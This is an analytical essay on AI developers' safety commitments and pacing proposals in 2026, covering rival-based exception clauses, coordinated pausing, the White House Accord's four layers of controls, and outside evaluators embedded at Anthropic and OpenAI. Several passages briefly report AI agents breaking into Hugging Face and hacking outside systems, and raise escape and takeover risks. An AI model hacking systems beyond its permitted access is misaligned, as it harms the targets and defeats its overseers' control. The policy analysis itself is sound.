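These exceptions can be read as an honest admission that one company's restraint may achieve little. If anyone can download a rival's model that explains how to break into a power station, an attacker will use it, and OpenAI's refusal to explain the same thing protects hardly anyone. Customers with legitimate reasons to ask would still lose a useful tool. A company that promised never to adjust its commitments might also break that promise quietly under pressure, whereas OpenAI has to announce any adjustment it makes.

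This argument works much better for misuse than for loss of control. A model that escapes from one company's computers doesn't make another company's model safer. If two developers each run a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster on its own, the combined chance is about 2 percent, so the second developer can't justify the risk it adds by citing the first developer's. Yet the exceptions in Anthropic's second version and OpenAI's framework cover AI research and self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking.

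The less charitable reading is that the exceptions make every promise depend on the least careful company. Suppose one developer drops its safeguards, and four others each relax theirs after judging that their own change adds only 5 percent to the total risk. Each might call its increase small, but together they would add more than 20 percent. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the company that dropped its safeguards limits the damage, though a company could meet it by being only slightly better than the worst.

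OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's system is dangerous and whether that rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It must announce a change, which gives outsiders a chance to object. Google DeepMind's wording was less definite, so outsiders had no equally clear sign to watch for.

### From separate promises to joint slowing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes the opposite response to a rival's dangerous model. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause the related research and tell the other developers, which would pause too. They would all resume only once they had met agreed safety conditions. One company's dangerous model would then make its rivals more careful, whereas an exception like OpenAI's may let them relax their safeguards.

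Support for slowing together grew inside the companies in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing alone. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures from computer scientists, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

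According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter called on the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. That is a smaller request than its supporters sometimes suggest, and someone could sign the letter without agreeing that a slowdown should start now. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

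Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. So a developer can pause on its own for a while, at least after an embarrassing incident. Pausing before anything has gone wrong, while rivals continue, is much harder to justify to investors.

Anthropic's chief executive turned the idea into a plan on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps:

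1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

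Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the proposal within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, did not. The US government then called it a hoax. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as leaving the rest to industry-wide rules.

In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why an agreement should be so hard. Four of the people supposedly trapped in the race (Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei) already said that AI posed a huge risk, and they could simply talk to one another. By September all four had publicly endorsed slowing down, and the remaining obstacles were mostly outside that group.

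### China, cartels and the company in front

The most common objection to slowing down is competition from China. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans are nine months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers maintain theirs, the lead lasts 18 months. Axios reports that American developers and officials also worry about open-weight models from China, which spread advanced capabilities beyond any company's or government's control.

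Amodei proposes tightening chip export controls so that Chinese developers slow down as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The 18 months would be longer if the controls worked or if Chinese developers progress partly by learning from American models, and shorter if Chinese companies got the chips anyway. Cooperation with China has barely started, although the White House has set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents.

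Antitrust law is a second obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be running a cartel. The concern is reasonable here because developers have had to keep releasing better models to keep charging the same price per token, and agreeing to release them more slowly would relieve that pressure at customers' expense. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

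Gan distinguishes agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. American guidance already lets officials weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of treating these collaborations as automatically illegal. But Gan doesn't claim that an exemption for pacing agreements would be harmless.

Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect today's leading companies. That risk depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's current position, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. If the rule instead stops everyone at a fixed capability level until safety improves, the follower catches up.

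AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level is developed in a country or worldwide. A leading developer has more to lose from such a rule than from a general speed limit, so its support for the rule is better evidence of sincerity. Amodei has since proposed both kinds of rule.

### The White House Accord

The industry's first joint commitment left speed out. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. Gan describes the four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to set up:

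- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may itself raise antitrust concerns.

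*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page agreement as voluntary, and it sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories left open turning the four layers into law later. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

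Gan's economic model predicts that the Accord will not slow development. Each company can still put as much compute as it likes into capability research, and it gains as much as before from getting ahead. Writing the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but would still let each company choose how fast to develop AI.

Even a voluntary promise to slow down would collapse in Gan's model. Once developers had slowed to the pace a common rule would set, another month of delay would reduce the danger by far less than a developer deciding for itself would require to justify waiting, so each one would speed up again. This prediction depends on Gan's assumption that the developers are competing for a very large prize. It also leaves out reputation and the chance that a company will hold back because it expects the others to do the same.

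The Accord's audits could still reduce the danger by leading to more or better safety research. If the same safety effort produced 25 percent more knowledge and nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's baseline would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the developers respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, which removes about a quarter of the benefit, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

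Gan does not model how well the audits would work. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls can fail the same way if executives can ignore them. An outside auditor and a board committee make that harder, but the Accord does not require companies to publish the audit results, so customers and recruits may have no new information for judging the companies.

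### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei considers permanent outside evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic admitted six METR staff in October. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

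The clearest change so far is in what the public learns. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, along with its criticism of the company's own account of that acceleration. Outsiders could not have worked out either from launch dates. But the evaluators cannot stop a training run or a release, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish.

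An evaluator could help developers slow down together without publishing their research secrets. For example, it could confirm that a company has kept to an agreed limit, though the developers have not yet agreed on one.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, in an amendment to its S-1, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

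The statement came five days after METR's two reports, so outside pressure may have contributed to it. But Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that it might reach the threshold "imminently". Anthropic and METR still differed slightly, because METR had thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the threshold, while Anthropic pointed to models it had yet to build.

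Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, crossing a threshold without the matching safeguards would have required a pause. By November 2026, the company only had to consider whether it was leading the race and whether the risk of catastrophe was significant. The statement therefore gave investors and the public important information but did not by itself force the company to slow down.

### What Anthropic will do alone

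Twenty days later, Anthropic did slow down a little. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with proposals for federal law and a list of steps the company was taking on its own. The table uses Parekh's account of both.

| | Anthropic's own steps | Proposed law for companies at or near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Using a new frontier model to improve the next one | 14-day wait, except for safety and security work | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
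| Training the next model | Pretraining put off from November until at least January | No training past set capability thresholds unless safety and security keep up |
| Releasing new frontier models | No general release until safeguards against misuse improve | Government or licensed testers could block a release |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff moving to safety and security, after dozens had already moved | No equivalent |

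These steps go further than the S-1 had suggested five weeks earlier. Anthropic announced them 11 days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

The 14-day wait probably has a small effect. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the improvement between the two. If the new model would make their work 10 percent faster, a two-week wait would set them back about a day and a half, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back six to nine days.

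The six-week delay to pretraining is a larger setback. In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind lowers a developer's odds against each rival by about 10 percent. With three evenly matched developers, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to about 31 percent. Amodei points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause in releases could be the largest setback, depending on how long it lasts, because it stops Anthropic from selling its best new work to most customers.

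Mowshowitz doubts the broader strategy behind these steps. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, even if rivals copy them, and that the company encourages others to race by racing itself. He also questions one piece of Amodei's evidence that good practices spread. Applicants may praise a responsible practice because they think this will help them get a job at Anthropic, which would lead the companies they turn down to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

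Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them at any time. He still considers a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but its chief executive wants a law that would make it and its closest rivals wait four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits Anthropic's restraint. Some of it may be bargaining, since Congress could shorten the wait he proposes, and a company risks little by asking for a rule that may never pass.
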